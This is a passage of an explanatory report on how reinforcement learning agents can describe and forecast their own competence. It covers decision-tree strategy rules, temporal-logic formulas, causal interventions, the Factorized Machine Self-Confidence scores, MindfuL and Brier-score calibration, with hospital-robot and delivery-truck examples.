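Sequeira and Gervasio are also exploring alerts for operators without technical training. The alerts would warn an operator when the agent is about to violate a condition or goal the operator has specified, and ask for input. A nurse could use a warning that the robot is about to leave its usual route, but not a Confidence score of −0.36. An alert based on the scores would also need a separate threshold for each agent, because a value that is normal for Hopper in mid-air could mean that the combat agent is completely uncertain about what to do with its tanks.

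## How can the conditions that change an agent's behaviour be found?

A sentence such as "on a wet floor, the robot keeps well away from the stairs" helps a nurse plan in a way that a raw score does not. To produce such sentences automatically, designers need readable descriptions of situations, names for the agent's kinds of behaviour, and a way to find out which behaviour occurs in which situations.

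### Learning rules from recorded runs

Acharya and colleagues combined these for their grid game of fuel pods and a chasing adversary. Their software starts by converting each state, which contains only positions, into features that a person can read. It adds the distances between things and yes-or-no comparisons of those distances, such as whether the agent is further from the goal than the adversary is. It also identifies pods by their situation, such as the pod closest to the goal. This gives 132 features for each moment.

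Next, someone who knows the task writes a list of milestones, which are notable events that software can detect by comparing one state with the next. In the grid game, these are reaching a pod, reaching the goal and getting caught. For the hospital robot, they might be collecting the supplies, passing the stairs and arriving at the ward.

The software then labels every moment with the next milestone the agent reached. This assumes that the agent's actions up to that point were a strategy for getting there. Four of the seven labels are for pods: the one closest to the agent, the one closest to the goal, the one furthest from the adversary, and any other pod. The remaining three are for reaching the goal, getting caught and running out of time. The researchers use "strategy" loosely, because an agent may reach a milestone it was not aiming for.

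Finally, a decision tree learns to predict the label from the features. At each branch, it picks the question that most reduces the mixture of labels, which the researchers measure with Gini impurity:

G = 1 − Σ p²

Here p is the share of moments with each label. A group split evenly between two labels has an impurity of 0.5, and a group with only one label has an impurity of 0. The tree stops growing when another question would reduce the impurity too little or when it reaches a maximum depth, which keeps it short enough to read. A separate tree predicts success or failure from the starting layout.

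One branch of the strategy tree predicts that the agent will go directly to the goal if it is closer to the goal than to the pod nearest the goal. A colleague who sees the agent in that position can expect it to finish without collecting that pod.

### How accurate are the rules?

Acharya and colleagues trained one pair of trees on real runs and another on runs imagined by the world model. They tested both pairs on the same real runs:

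| The tree predicts | Training data | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Real runs | 86.92% | 65.86% |
| Outcome | Imagined runs | 85.91% | 63.07% |
| Strategy | Real runs | 78.36% | 43.62% |
| Strategy | Imagined runs | 75.52% | 37.76% |

The first tree was wrong more than half the time on the rarer outcome. Its accuracy on successes and its accuracy on failures average 65.86%, so they add up to 131.72%. The higher one must be between 86.92% and 100%, which leaves only 32% to 45% for the other. These figures are possible only if the lower accuracy was on the rarer outcome and the more common outcome made up at least 81% of the runs. Always predicting the more common outcome would therefore have been correct at least 81% of the time, so the tree improved on this by about six percentage points at most.

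The strategy trees have the same problem. Acharya and colleagues attribute it to unbalanced labels, which leave too few examples of the rarer strategies for the tree to learn their conditions. They suggest collecting more data or reconsidering the milestones. They also left failed runs out of the strategy data, so the tree describes only what the agent does on its way to success. Two of the seven labels, getting caught and running out of time, should therefore not occur. If the other five remained, always giving the same answer would have a balanced accuracy of 20%, so the tree did learn something. But a nurse could not use a tree like this to find out what a robot tends to do before it gets stuck.

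Training the trees on imagined runs instead of real ones reduced accuracy by only one to three percentage points. This is promising because designers could look for risky conditions before sending an agent somewhere new, and could rerun the same starting position many times to see how much the results vary. However, the trees trained on real and imagined runs arranged their conditions differently, so a colleague could get different explanations of the same behaviour from two sets of rules that are about equally accurate.

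### Finding strategies without milestones

A person chooses the milestones, so the method can only find conditions for behaviour that somebody thought to name. Acharya and colleagues suggest automating the choice with clustering or temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events.

Charles River Analytics' *Scientists Teach Artificial Intelligence Agents to Know Their Own Strengths* describes an attempt to identify an agent's strategies from its behaviour alone. The work was part of ALPACA, a project the American research company ran under a separate contract in DARPA's programme. The team trained an agent on slippery and normal surfaces in MiniGrid, a simple grid world, and the agent learned the same two habits as the hospital robot. The team analysed its paths over many trials and found clusters that matched the two strategies. However, the company gives no error rate,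 and the team already knew the strategies, which are easy to tell apart on a map.

Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, attempted something similar in StarCraft II, where strategies are much harder to see. They described each step of the combat task with 51 features, such as which side had the stronger force and what each type of unit was doing. They clustered the runs by their conditions and by the order of the agent's actions, then searched each cluster for temporal-logic formulas that fitted templates. One template links a condition C to an action A:

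F(C and X(G[0, d; r](A)))

F means "at some point", X means "from the next step", and G[0, d; r] means "for a period of length d, at least a fraction r of the time". If d is 10 and r is 0.9, a formula for the hospital robot might mean that at some point the floor is wet and the robot then stays a metre from the stairs for at least 90% of the next ten steps or so. The formula allows exceptions because a trained agent often chooses actions partly at random and would eventually break a strict rule. A second template describes an action that the agent continues until it reaches a goal.

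In a complicated game, many formulas are true of an agent's runs by accident. To filter these out, the researchers also recorded an agent that acted entirely at random, and scored each formula by how much better it fitted the trained agent:

D = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − q)]

Here p is the share of the agent's runs that satisfy the formula, and q is the same share for the random agent. A formula counts only if p is at least q. In one cluster, for example, the enemy had no Starport (the building that supplies Banshee aircraft) at some point in 72% of the agent's runs and 54% of random runs, so this condition scored only 0.07. The agent's ground units then waited for 200 steps in 44% of its runs, which almost never happened in random runs, and that formula scored 1.76.

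Sequeira and colleagues first tested the method on an agent with hand-written rules, so they could compare the recovered strategies with the true ones. Under one rule, the agent attacked the command centre with only its Banshee aircraft whenever it had them. In every run in one cluster, the method detected that the Banshees targeted the centre for 60 steps once they appeared, while the ground units held still. This is good evidence that the method can recover a real strategy, but the test was favourable because the researchers had chosen the features partly with those rules in mind and judged the match themselves.

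The deep reinforcement learning agent was harder to analyse. It destroyed the command centre in 13% of runs, compared with 52% for the hand-written agent and 4% for the random one. In the largest cluster, which contained 535 of the 900 runs analysed, its units mostly wandered. The method found no formula for the wandering, so the researchers infer that the agent was indecisive and had no plan. They may be right, but the method would also have found no formula if the agent had a plan that could not be expressed with the 51 features.

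The formulas are also easy to misread as describing the agent's usual behaviour. A run satisfies the condition template if the action follows the condition once, even if the agent does something else every other time. "Wet floor, then detour" could therefore be true of a robot that usually takes the short path when the floor is wet. One of the formulas for the wandering cluster had d = 0, so a single step of targeting the command centre satisfied it. A designer who turns such formulas into advice for colleagues would also need to count how often the action follows the condition.

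### Changing the situation until the result changes

A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to a single situation that would lead to a different result. *Outcome-Guided Counterfactuals for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Yeh, Sequeira and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who wants to know what makes a self-driving car treat a street as risky. If adding jaywalkers to the scene increases the car's Riskiness score, the person learns that the car takes pedestrians into account.

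Complex scenes are difficult to edit without producing nonsense, so Yeh and colleagues trained a neural network called a variational autoencoder on recorded runs. The network compresses each observation into a short list of numbers, which it uses to reconstruct the observation and predict the agent's Value, Confidence and Riskiness. The software adjusts the list to change one of these predictions, and also moves it towards scenes the network can reconstruct well, which tend to be more realistic. It repeats both adjustments until the prediction has changed by a set amount, such as 0.5 for Confidence, and then converts the list back into a scene.

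The alternative is to search the recordings for the most similar scene with a sufficiently different score. In the StarCraft task, the search always found one, but it differed from the original by an average of 1,746 on a measure that roughly counts changed features. A colleague could hardly tell which of these differences mattered. The adjusted scenes differed by an average of 83 and reached the required score in 97% of cases, but they were less realistic, with an average anomaly score of 34 against 8 for recorded scenes. Training the network to reconstruct scenes and make predictions at the same time worked better than adding the predictions later, which lowered the success rate to 81% and raised the number of clearly anomalous scenes from 46 to 107.

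But "success" here means that the network predicted the required change in the score. Yeh and colleagues did not run the agent on the new scenes to check whether its Confidence actually changed, or test whether the scenes help people. They suggest that counterfactuals might provide "weak evidence" of a causal link. *GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) also uses altered images, to help people understand an agent's strategies.

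### Does the condition cause the behaviour?

Acharya and colleagues define a condition as a combination of features that correlates with a strategy. This accurately describes what a decision tree finds, but people will naturally read "when the floor is wet, the robot avoids the stairs" as a statement about cause.

Suppose the cleaners put out a yellow sign whenever they mop, so that in every recorded run the floor is wet exactly when there is a sign. The recordings would fit a robot that reacts to its wheels slipping as well as one that reacts to the sign, so the tree may use either the wet floor or the sign. If a pipe leaks overnight and nobody puts out a sign, the first robot takes the wide path and the second takes the short one, past the top of the stairs.

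In a simulator, designers can set the floor and the sign independently and keep everything else the same. This is called an intervention:

| Floor | Sign | Robot that reacts to slipping | Robot that reacts to the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | No | Short path | Short path |
| Wet | Yes | Wide path | Wide path |
| Wet | No | Wide path | Short path, with a risk of falling |
| Dry | Yes | Short path | Wide path |

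The recordings contain only the first two rows, where the robots behave identically. Researchers write the difference as P(wide | wet) against P(wide | do(wet)). The first is the probability of a wide path in runs where the floor happened to be wet, and the second is the probability when somebody makes it wet. The effect of the floor on the robot's choice is

P(wide | do(wet)) − P(wide | do(dry))

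Water does not change the behaviour of the robot that reacts to the sign, even though the two are perfectly correlated in the recordings, but it still makes that robot fall. Designers therefore have to measure behaviour and results separately, because a condition that changes one may not change the other. For behaviour, the hospital could use a measure of the kind that Rachum and colleagues propose, such as the number of deliveries that pass close to the stairs, and compare its values with the floor set to wet and then to dry.

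*When Should Reinforcement Learning Use Causal Reasoning?* identifies the order of events and the ability to act on an environment as the two most powerful sources of information about causes. Recordings preserve the order of events, but designers have to rerun the agent to see what happens when they change a condition.

Glossop, Panerati and colleagues (2022), in *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection*, ran experiments of this kind on simulated controllers, disturbing their actions, their observations or the physics of the simulation. Because the researchers introduced each disturbance themselves, they could attribute the loss of performance to it. The controllers were most robust to disturbed actions. If this result carried over to the hospital robot, faulty sensors and unfamiliar floors would deserve more attention than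 imprecise motors.

In the grid game, an intervention that moves one pod changes many of the 132 features at once, because most of the features are distances or comparisons of distances. An experimenter can therefore test the effect of the pod's position, but not the effect of any single feature in the tree.

Some interventions can also make a task impossible. *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a simulated pushing task in which the shape of the goal changed in every training episode, which occasionally made the task unsolvable. Designers cannot learn anything about the agent's competence from a failure in those episodes.

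Running the intervention in a learned world model is riskier than running it in a simulator that engineers built. If the model's training data always paired wet floors with signs, the model may have learned that pairing, and its predictions for a wet floor without a sign could be wrong. Research on other kinds of learned models suggests this danger is real. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) found that models became less accurate when somebody set a variable by intervention. The drop in accuracy was strongly correlated with how much the models' internal representations of different variables depended on one another. Training that forced those representations to be independent improved accuracy in these cases, but it requires some data from interventions.

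Researchers can also intervene inside the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied an agent that solves Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The researchers trained probes, simple classifiers that detect the agent's planned moves in its network's activity, and then used them to alter that activity and push the agent towards a different plan. This worked in 90% to 99% of attempts to change the agent's own route, depending on the layer of the network, and in 56% to 81% of attempts to change a box's route. Probes with random settings worked in at most 34% of attempts. The internal plans therefore helped cause the behaviour. A similar experiment could test whether the hospital robot's detour depends on an internal signal for "wet" or one for "sign", if designers have access to the network and know what to look for.

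### What has ALPACA demonstrated?

ALPACA is meant to produce competence statements about causes. Its software is supposed to learn probabilistic causal models of how conditions such as weather and terrain change the chances of different results, and to generate readable statements from them. The idea of using a causal model for explanations is older. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* describes an agent that learns a causal model during training, which software then uses to explain the agent's behaviour through counterfactuals. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, look for a small set of causal factors behind individual actions, which is a narrower task than describing where an agent is competent.

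After MiniGrid, Charles River Analytics planned to train an agent in AirSim, a realistic simulator for drones and cars, and then transfer it to the Campus Jackal, a robot for outdoor navigation. The company's project page, *ALPACA*, describes an interface that reports the system's performance and recommends when to make adjustments. Jeff Druce, who leads the project, claims that it has "changed the game". But the company's descriptions of the project contain no example of a generated statement, no measure of accuracy and no study with operators.

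The project's university partners have published firmer results on a narrower problem. In *New DARPA Project on Competency-Aware Machine Learning* (2020), UT Austin announced research on how robots could model the competence of their own perception. Rabiee, Basich and colleagues then taught a robot to predict where errors in its vision would stop it from completing a route, in *Competence-Aware Path Planning via Introspective Perception* (2021), a paper funded under the same contract as ALPACA.

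The robot judges distances by comparing images from two cameras. During training, a depth camera supplied the correct distances, and a neural network learned which parts of an image lead to errors. A second model used those parts to predict failures, including collisions and cases where the robot stops for an obstacle that isn't there. The route planner then avoided stretches where failure was likely. Rabiee and colleagues compared this with a planner that learned only from the places where the robot had already failed:

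| Test | Tasks | Completed with failure prediction | Completed by learning from past failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated city in AirSim | 100 | 97% | 83% |
| Real robot in a maze | 11 | 100% | 73% |
| Real robot on one floor of a building | 20 | 100% | 80% |

There were few real-world tasks, but the advantage appeared in all three settings, none of which the robot had seen in training. The researchers also trained a network to predict failures directly from whole images. It did about as well as their method in a familiar environment but much worse in a new one.

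These experiments support the claim that a robot can anticipate some of its failures in a new place, but they do not test ALPACA's causal statements. The real robot was a Husky, not a Jackal, and it followed routes from a conventional planner instead of a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The software marked suspicious parts of an image without identifying the condition they had in common. The researchers recognised the sources of failure as reflective surfaces and obstacles without texture. *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty* (2024) describes a later planner that also steers away from parts of the scene where the vision model's competence is low. A robot with either planner might avoid a corridor in the hospital, but somebody would still have to look through its images to find that the cause was a glass door.

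## How can an agent estimate whether it will succeed?

A nurse who knows that the robot avoids the stairs on wet floors can predict its route, but before sending it out, she also needs to know whether the delivery is likely to arrive on time. That depends on the route, the deadline, the floor and the quality of the robot's planning. Israelsen and colleagues break the question into parts with a framework called Factorized Machine Self-Confidence, where "self-confidence" means a set of numbers that software calculates from the agent's decision-making process.

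### The five factors

The framework has five factors, each with its own score. The last column uses the researchers' example of a truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang hunts it:

| Factor | Question | What would lower the score |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome assessment | Are the likely results good enough for the person who set the standard? | A compulsory detour or a tighter deadline |
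| Solver quality | Does the agent's planning method find good enough decisions? | Less simulation before each decision |
| Model quality | Does the agent's model of the world match reality? | A coarser map of positions and times |
| Alignment with the user's intent | Do the agent's goals and rewards express what the person wants? | Instructions from the dispatcher that the software may have mistranslated |
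| Past experience | How have this agent and similar ones done on similar tasks? | Poor results on the same road network |

Only outcome assessment and solver quality have detailed working implementations. The others are harder because they concern choices designers made before the agent started planning. Standard statistical tests can assess model quality by measuring how probable the recorded traces are under the agent's model, but a truck has no traces from a road network it has never driven. For alignment, Israelsen and colleagues know of no technique for checking whether a model includes everything the user cares about.

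Past experience would cover facts that no designer put into the model. If fuel became expensive, for instance, the gang might give up each chase after a fixed distance, or wait in ambush where escape is difficult. Another company's truck might encounter these tactics first. The researchers describe what a score for such knowledge should do, but not how to calculate it.

### Why the value function is not enough

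A reinforcement learning agent's value function doesn't work as a forecast of success, because it estimates total future reward, which can also depend on other things. The truck, for example, loses 100 points for every step on the road, loses 1,000 if the gang catches it and gains 1,000 when it arrives, so a low value could mean either a long trip or a likely capture.

Suppose one route always gets the truck to its destination in eight steps, for a total reward of 200. A shorter route gets it there in two steps 70% of the time, for a total of 800, but the other 30% of the time the gang catches it after two steps, for a total of −1,200. Without discounting, the expected reward is 200 on both routes (0.7 × 800 − 0.3 × 1,200 = 200 for the shorter one). Because the average doesn't show the spread of results and fast deliveries offset captures, a dispatcher who saw only this figure could not tell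 a truck that always arrives from one that is caught 30% of the time.

The scale of the expected reward is also arbitrary. If the designers multiplied every reward by ten, the truck would behave the same, but its expected reward would be 2,000. A dispatcher therefore cannot interpret the number without knowing how the designers chose the rewards, which they often adjust until the agent behaves well. Setting a minimum value for every situation would also be impractical, since the truck will never encounter most of them.

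Israelsen and colleagues instead score the agent's results with a separate measure they call a meta-utility. It leaves the agent's policy unchanged and reflects how much the evaluator cares about exceeding the standard or falling short of it. They considered cumulative prospect theory, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's account of how people judge risky choices. In this theory, losses typically count for more than equal gains, and people give too much weight to extreme results. Because it would require a separate set of curves for each user, they chose a simpler measure that financial analysts use to compare investments.

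### Scoring simulated runs against a standard

Before the truck leaves, the software simulates the journey many times with the agent's policy and its model of the world. Each run has a result z, such as its total reward, and the evaluator supplies the lowest acceptable result, z*. The software then calculates two averages over all the runs:

U = average of max(z − z*, 0)

L = average of max(z* − z, 0)

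U is the average excess above the standard, and L is the average shortfall below it. A run that meets the standard adds nothing to L, and a run that misses it adds nothing to U. The outcome assessment is

Outcome assessment = (Uᵏ − Lᵏ) / (Uᵏ + Lᵏ)

The constant k sets how steeply the score changes around zero, and the researchers plot the curve with k = 1. The score is 1 if no run falls short, −1 if every run does, and 0 if excess and shortfall balance.

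For example, suppose ten simulated runs differ from the standard by +4, +3, +3, +2, +2, +1, +1, −1, −2 and −8. Seven runs exceed it by a total of 16, so U is 1.6. The other three fall short by a total of 11, so L is 1.1. The outcome assessment is (1.6 − 1.1) / (1.6 + 1.1), or about 0.19. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, it is about 0.59, which is the excess as a share of the total excess and shortfall. Seven of the ten runs succeed, but the result is only slightly better than even because one failure is severe. If that run had missed the standard by 1 instead of 8, the share would rise to 0.80 with the same number of successes.

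The 0.59 is therefore not a probability of success, though a nurse who saw it on a screen would probably read it as one. When only success or failure matters, Israelsen and colleagues suggest comparing the number of runs above the standard with the number below it. Here the ratio is 7 to 3, which gives a 70% probability of success. A hospital might want both figures, since the 70% treats a late delivery and a robot's fall down the stairs as equal failures.

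The score also loses information. If all ten margins were a hundred times larger, the score would still be 0.19. A moderately positive score can come from many small gains and a rare disaster, or from a rare large gain and many small losses. A perfect score from a few runs is weak evidence, because an agent that fails one time in five would still complete ten runs without a failure about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11).

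In a test of the score on the truck, the standard was a total reward of zero, which the truck meets if it arrives within ten steps without being caught. In 10,000 simulated runs on one road network with the best possible policy, the truck was caught by the gang slightly more often than it got through, and the score was negative. More training could not have improved this, because the difficulty lay in the roads and the starting positions. In a comparison of three networks, with 1,000 runs on each, the score was −1 where the truck could not avoid capture, still negative where only a few routes led to the destination, and positive where there were several ways to escape.

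### Is the task hard, or is the planning poor?

A low outcome assessment doesn't show its cause. Israelsen and colleagues demonstrated this on the easiest of the three networks by stopping the policy calculation too early. Every simulated run then ended below zero, and the score fell to −1, the same as on the impossible network. A dispatcher would cancel the delivery in both cases, but on the easy network the better response is to give the software more time.

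Solver quality is meant to tell these cases apart. It compares the agent's usual planner with a trusted one that has more computing time or memory. The software simulates runs with the usual planner and describes the total rewards by their mean and standard deviation. It then measures how little this distribution overlaps with the trusted planner's, using a statistic called the Hellinger distance, H, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap at all. The comparison is

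M = ± H × √(difference between the means / range of rewards)

with a plus sign if the usual planner does better. The square root keeps a tiny difference from looking important when rewards vary by thousands. A final step converts M to a score between 0 and 2, where 1 means that the planners are equally good. Anyone who implements this step should check the formula in the paper, 2 / (1 + e^(−M/5)). For values of M between −1 and 1, it gives only scores from 0.90 to 1.10, whereas the researchers say that the score should level off in that range and report a 0.83 for one planner. Multiplying M by 5 would fit their description better.

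The trusted planner is too slow to run on the truck. The researchers therefore ran it beforehand on 341 randomly generated road networks and trained neural networks to predict its rewards from features of the task. The truck can then compare its own rewards with the planner's predicted rewards.

The tests used planners that look different numbers of steps ahead, and some that were adequate on a small network were incompetent on a larger one. On a network of 13 intersections, the trusted planner looked 9 steps ahead. Planners that looked 6 to 10 steps ahead did about as well, while those that looked only 1 to 3 ahead did much worse. On a network of 45 intersections, the trusted planner looked 25 steps ahead, and only planners that looked 22 or 28 ahead matched it.

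Looking further ahead did not always help either. On the large map, the planner that looked one step ahead scored 0.83, better than some that looked further. The paper suggests that a planner with moderate foresight detects enough danger to hesitate and is then penalized for standing still.

For this reason, they recommend reporting the two scores together. The outcome assessment is trustworthy only if solver quality is good, and both depend on the model of the world. If a single figure is necessary, they mention reporting the lowest of the five as one option.

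### Results that are not rewards

The truck's total reward mixes up two things a dispatcher might want to know separately. A truck that skilfully avoids the gang for a long time loses 100 points per step while doing so, so the score mainly reflects how quickly it arrives. Generalised outcome assessment gets around this by letting people define the results in their own terms and rank them from worst to best:

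U = sum of (z − z* + 1) × P(z), for results at or above the standard

L = sum of (z* − z) × P(z), for results below it

z is the rank of a result, z* is the rank of the lowest acceptable result, and P(z) is the share of simulated runs that end with a result of rank z. The extra 1 makes a run that exactly meets the standard count in the agent's favour.

Suppose hospital staff rank the outcomes of a robot's deliveries from worst to best as a fall (1), no delivery (2), late (3) and on time (4), and accept late or on-time deliveries. If 5% of simulated deliveries end in a fall, 10% are never made, 25% are late and 60% are on time, then U is 1 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.60 = 1.45 and L is 1 × 0.10 + 2 × 0.05 = 0.20. U divided by the sum of U and L is about 0.88.

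The ranks let people set the standard, but they also determine how much worse one outcome is than another. In this example, a fall counts as twice as bad as a missing delivery. If the staff split "no delivery" into "robot returned" and "robot lost", a fall would count as three times as bad as the mildest failure, even though the robot had not changed. Staff who consider a fall a hundred times worse would do better to report its probability separately, which the method allows.

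*A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2022) connects this version with a further extension to learned world models, citing work by Conlon, Acharya and colleagues on autonomous vehicles that use deep reinforcement learning. Designers of such a vehicle don't need to write down the probability of every next position, because the software can sample imagined runs from the neural network, as in the grid game. The score depends only on the final results, so it works the same way whether the runs come from an engineer's equations or a neural network.

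Learned models make this practical for much more complicated tasks, but small errors can accumulate over a long run. If each predicted step had a 1% chance of being seriously wrong, about 40% of 50-step runs would contain at least one serious error.

### Reassessing along the way

A forecast made before departure can go out of date. In *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023), the agent repeats its simulations only when it observes something that was unlikely under its model. Repeating them at every step would waste computing time when nothing has changed.

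Their test for this is the surprise index, which adds up the probabilities of every result less likely than the one observed. Suppose the agent assigns a probability of 0.60 to seeing no craters, 0.30 to one, 0.06 to two, 0.03 to three and 0.01 to four. If it sees one crater, the index is 0.06 + 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.10. If it sees three, the index is 0.01. The researchers set the threshold at 0.05, so three craters would trigger a new assessment, but one would not. The software calculates an index for each quantity it monitors and uses the lowest.

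For simple counts, this definition can trigger a new assessment even when the agent's prediction was correct. If the agent were 97% sure of seeing no craters and saw none, the index would be at most 0.03, low enough to trigger one. Including the probability of the observed result in the index, as ordinary significance tests do, would prevent this. The error only wastes computing time, because it causes unnecessary assessments but doesn't suppress useful ones.

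Conlon and colleagues tested the method in a simulated rescue mission on a 50 × 50 grid. The agent had to deliver cargo to any one of three places. Craters damaged it, and dust made its movements less predictable. It had learned its routes by reinforcement learning without any obstacles, so it did not know how to steer around them and depended on choosing the right destination. The researchers compared three ways of choosing:

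- at random
- by the highest outcome assessment before departure
- by the highest outcome assessment, with a new assessment and possibly a new destination after each surprise

Each method had 100 attempts in an unchanging environment and 100 in one where the obstacles moved at step 10 without the agent's knowledge. In the unchanging environment, both kinds of assessment led to significantly more deliveries than random choice, with no difference between the two. When the obstacles moved, the event-triggered version did significantly better than both the single assessment (p < 0.0001) and random choice.

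In a second experiment, the researchers added or removed obstacles at steps 10 and 30. The task went from easy to hard to easy in 100 runs, and from hard to easy to hard in another 100. The agent's confidence differed significantly between the two groups at the start and after each change. This shows that the forecasts responded to difficulty, but not that they were accurate.

The results are good evidence that an agent with an outdated map benefits from checking it. It is unclear how much the surprise test itself contributes, because the experiments did not include an agent that reassesses every few steps. The agent's model also had exactly the right rules for movement and lacked only the new obstacles. If a hospital robot's model were wrong about how its wheels behave on a wet floor, new simulations would contain the same mistake.

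### Comparing the present with past experience

MindfuL, which BAE Systems and MIT developed in DARPA's programme, relies on stored experience instead of simulated futures. Allen (2021) led the project and describes it in her University of Maryland doctoral thesis, *Towards Trust and Transparency in Deep Learning Systems*. She first examined a deep reinforcement learning agent that chases a faster target with only uncertain information about the target's position. Over 5,000 games, the agent caught the target more than twice as often as a simple rule that steers towards the target.

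Allen recorded the activity of 702 units in the agent's network, compressed the recordings to two dimensions and sorted the games into 13 clusters. Several clusters matched recognisable strategies, such as a head-on approach or an L-shaped turn, and three contained only wins. A partner who recognised one of these strategies early in a game would have a useful forecast, but Allen identified them from complete games.

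She also proposed a measure of "commitment", which is high if the network's activity varies little over time. Commitment was significantly higher in games the agent won. But Allen calculated it from the whole game, and the entropy formula behind it can reach larger values in longer games. Games that ran out of time are the longest, so some of the difference may reflect the length of the game rather than the agent's decisiveness.

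MindfuL's live forecasts are about a different system, a neural network that labels camera images from a simulated ground robot as "blocked" if there is an obstacle within six metres and "free" if there isn't. The network learned from labelled images rather than by reinforcement, but the forecasting problem is similar. MindfuL represents each image as a mixture of topics, which are combinations of visual features that often occur together. Other models then use the mixture to predict which strategy the network will use and whether its label will be right.

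The strategy forecast was correct for 64% of about 48,000 images, with 11 strategies to choose from. The forecast of success appeared excellent on the training images and much worse on test images with new obstacles:

| | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifier was right | 96% | 69% |
| MindfuL correctly predicted whether it would be right | 98.8% | 68% |

Allen compares the 68% with a 50% chance of guessing correctly. A fairer baseline is to always predict that the classifier will be right, which would have been correct 69% of the time. MindfuL may still have caught some errors that this baseline would miss, but its overall accuracy was no better. Its forecasts lost most of their value when the classifier became unreliable and a warning would have mattered most.

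MindfuL also counts how many stored images resemble the current one. It compares their topic mixtures with a standard measure of the difference between probability distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ P(x) log[P(x) / Q(x)]

P(x) and Q(x) are the weights of topic x in the current and stored images. D is 0 if the mixtures are identical. When Allen simulated a camera that had fallen out of its housing, the number of similar past experiences dropped from about 10,000 to about 200. This is a promising result for a check that, together with MindfuL's other calculations, took less than two seconds. But a fallen camera is an obvious fault, and a single example doesn't show how often the check would miss subtler changes or raise false alarms.

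### Confident forecasts from a wrong model

The main weakness of outcome assessment is that the agent's own model produces the simulated runs. Suppose the hospital robot's world model was learned entirely on dry floors and predicts a 0.1% chance of falling near the stairs on each delivery, while the real chance on today's wet floor is 10%. Over 1,000 deliveries, the robot would fall about once in simulation but about 100 times in reality. Running a million simulations would only estimate the model's 0.1% more precisely.

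Israelsen and colleagues compare this with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill tend to overestimate it because they know too little to notice their mistakes. Their framework has two partial safeguards. A poor score for model quality should make people doubt a good outcome assessment, and a person sets the standard, so the agent cannot lower it. But model quality is one of three factors that have not been fully implemented. A standard based on the agent's own rewards offers less protection, because the agent may have learned to collect rewards in a way its designers did not intend.

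An ensemble of world models addresses part of the problem if the software simulates the delivery separately with each one. Suppose five models put the chance of success at 96%, 95%, 94%, 62% and 48%. The average is 79%, but displaying only the average would hide the disagreement. Disagreement this wide suggests that the uncertainty comes from inexperience, so the nurse would do better to keep the robot back. If all five models had predicted 79%, the uncertainty would appear to be due to chance. The software loses the separate forecasts if it switches between models during a run.

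Good evidence shows that ensembles help, at least for classifiers. In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues compared several methods of estimating uncertainty on data that was progressively less like the training data. Ensembles generally did best, but every method became less reliable as the difference grew. Ensembles also share the weakness of the toolkit's Familiarity score, since models trained on data with the same gap can all give the same wrong answer.

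Tests for unfamiliar inputs, such as MindfuL's count of similar images, can catch some of these cases because they don't require the models to disagree. But an unfamiliar situation isn't always difficult. A repainted corridor could look entirely new to a robot that can drive through it without trouble. A thin film of water may look like dry floor to a camera and still make the robot slip. The surprise index can detect the water from the robot's movement if the software monitors wheel slip, but only after the robot has started to skid. A cautious design would combine these checks and withhold the forecast if any of them failed, though this would cause more interruptions.

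### Checking forecasts against results

Because every internal check can fail, the only way to validate forecasts is to compare them with what actually happens. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for this:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability of success, and o is 1 if the agent succeeded and 0 if it failed. A lower score is better, and a perfect score is 0. If an agent gives each of ten deliveries an 80% chance and eight succeed, the score is 0.16. If only five succeed, the score is 0.34. The forecast must be a probability, so this test works for the version of outcome assessment that counts successes, but not for the 0.59 from the ten simulated runs.

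An agent that fails every delivery and forecasts every failure gets a perfect Brier score of 0, so a good score doesn't mean that the agent is competent. Calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful either. Suppose a robot succeeds in 99% of deliveries on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, and the floors are wet for one delivery in ten. If it forecasts 94.1% for every delivery, it is calibrated on average, and its expected Brier score is about 0.056. If it forecasts 99% on dry floors and 50% on wet ones, it is also calibrated, but its score improves to about 0.034. Only the second set of forecasts would help a nurse decide when to carry the supplies herself. Designers should therefore compare an agent's score with that of a constant forecast at its average success rate. In the same comparison for accuracy, MindfuL's 68% would not have beaten a constant forecast.

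Estimating an agent's success rate also requires enough runs in each condition. If a robot succeeds in 10 of 20 deliveries on wet floors, its true success rate there could plausibly be from about 30% to 70%. If 10% of deliveries are usually on wet floors, a test of 200 deliveries would include only about 20 in the condition that matters most.

Israelsen and colleagues report that, in related studies, model-based deep reinforcement learning agents made well-calibrated forecasts over long runs on several noisy tasks. Reports based on their scores also improved people's decisions about when to send out the truck. These findings support the method for tasks the world model represents well. The MindfuL results show how far forecasts can deteriorate when the test conditions are new.

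DARPA asked its contractors for a broader set of measures:

- coverage, or whether the assessment includes everything that influences competence
- correctness, or whether it gets the effect of each influence right
- fidelity, or whether it predicts the level of competence accurately
- reliability, or whether the agent maintains the level it stated

The Brier score mainly tests fidelity. If the floors stayed dry for months, an agent could score well even though its assessment ignores water. Designers can test coverage by changing one condition at a time and checking whether the agent's forecasts change along with its results.

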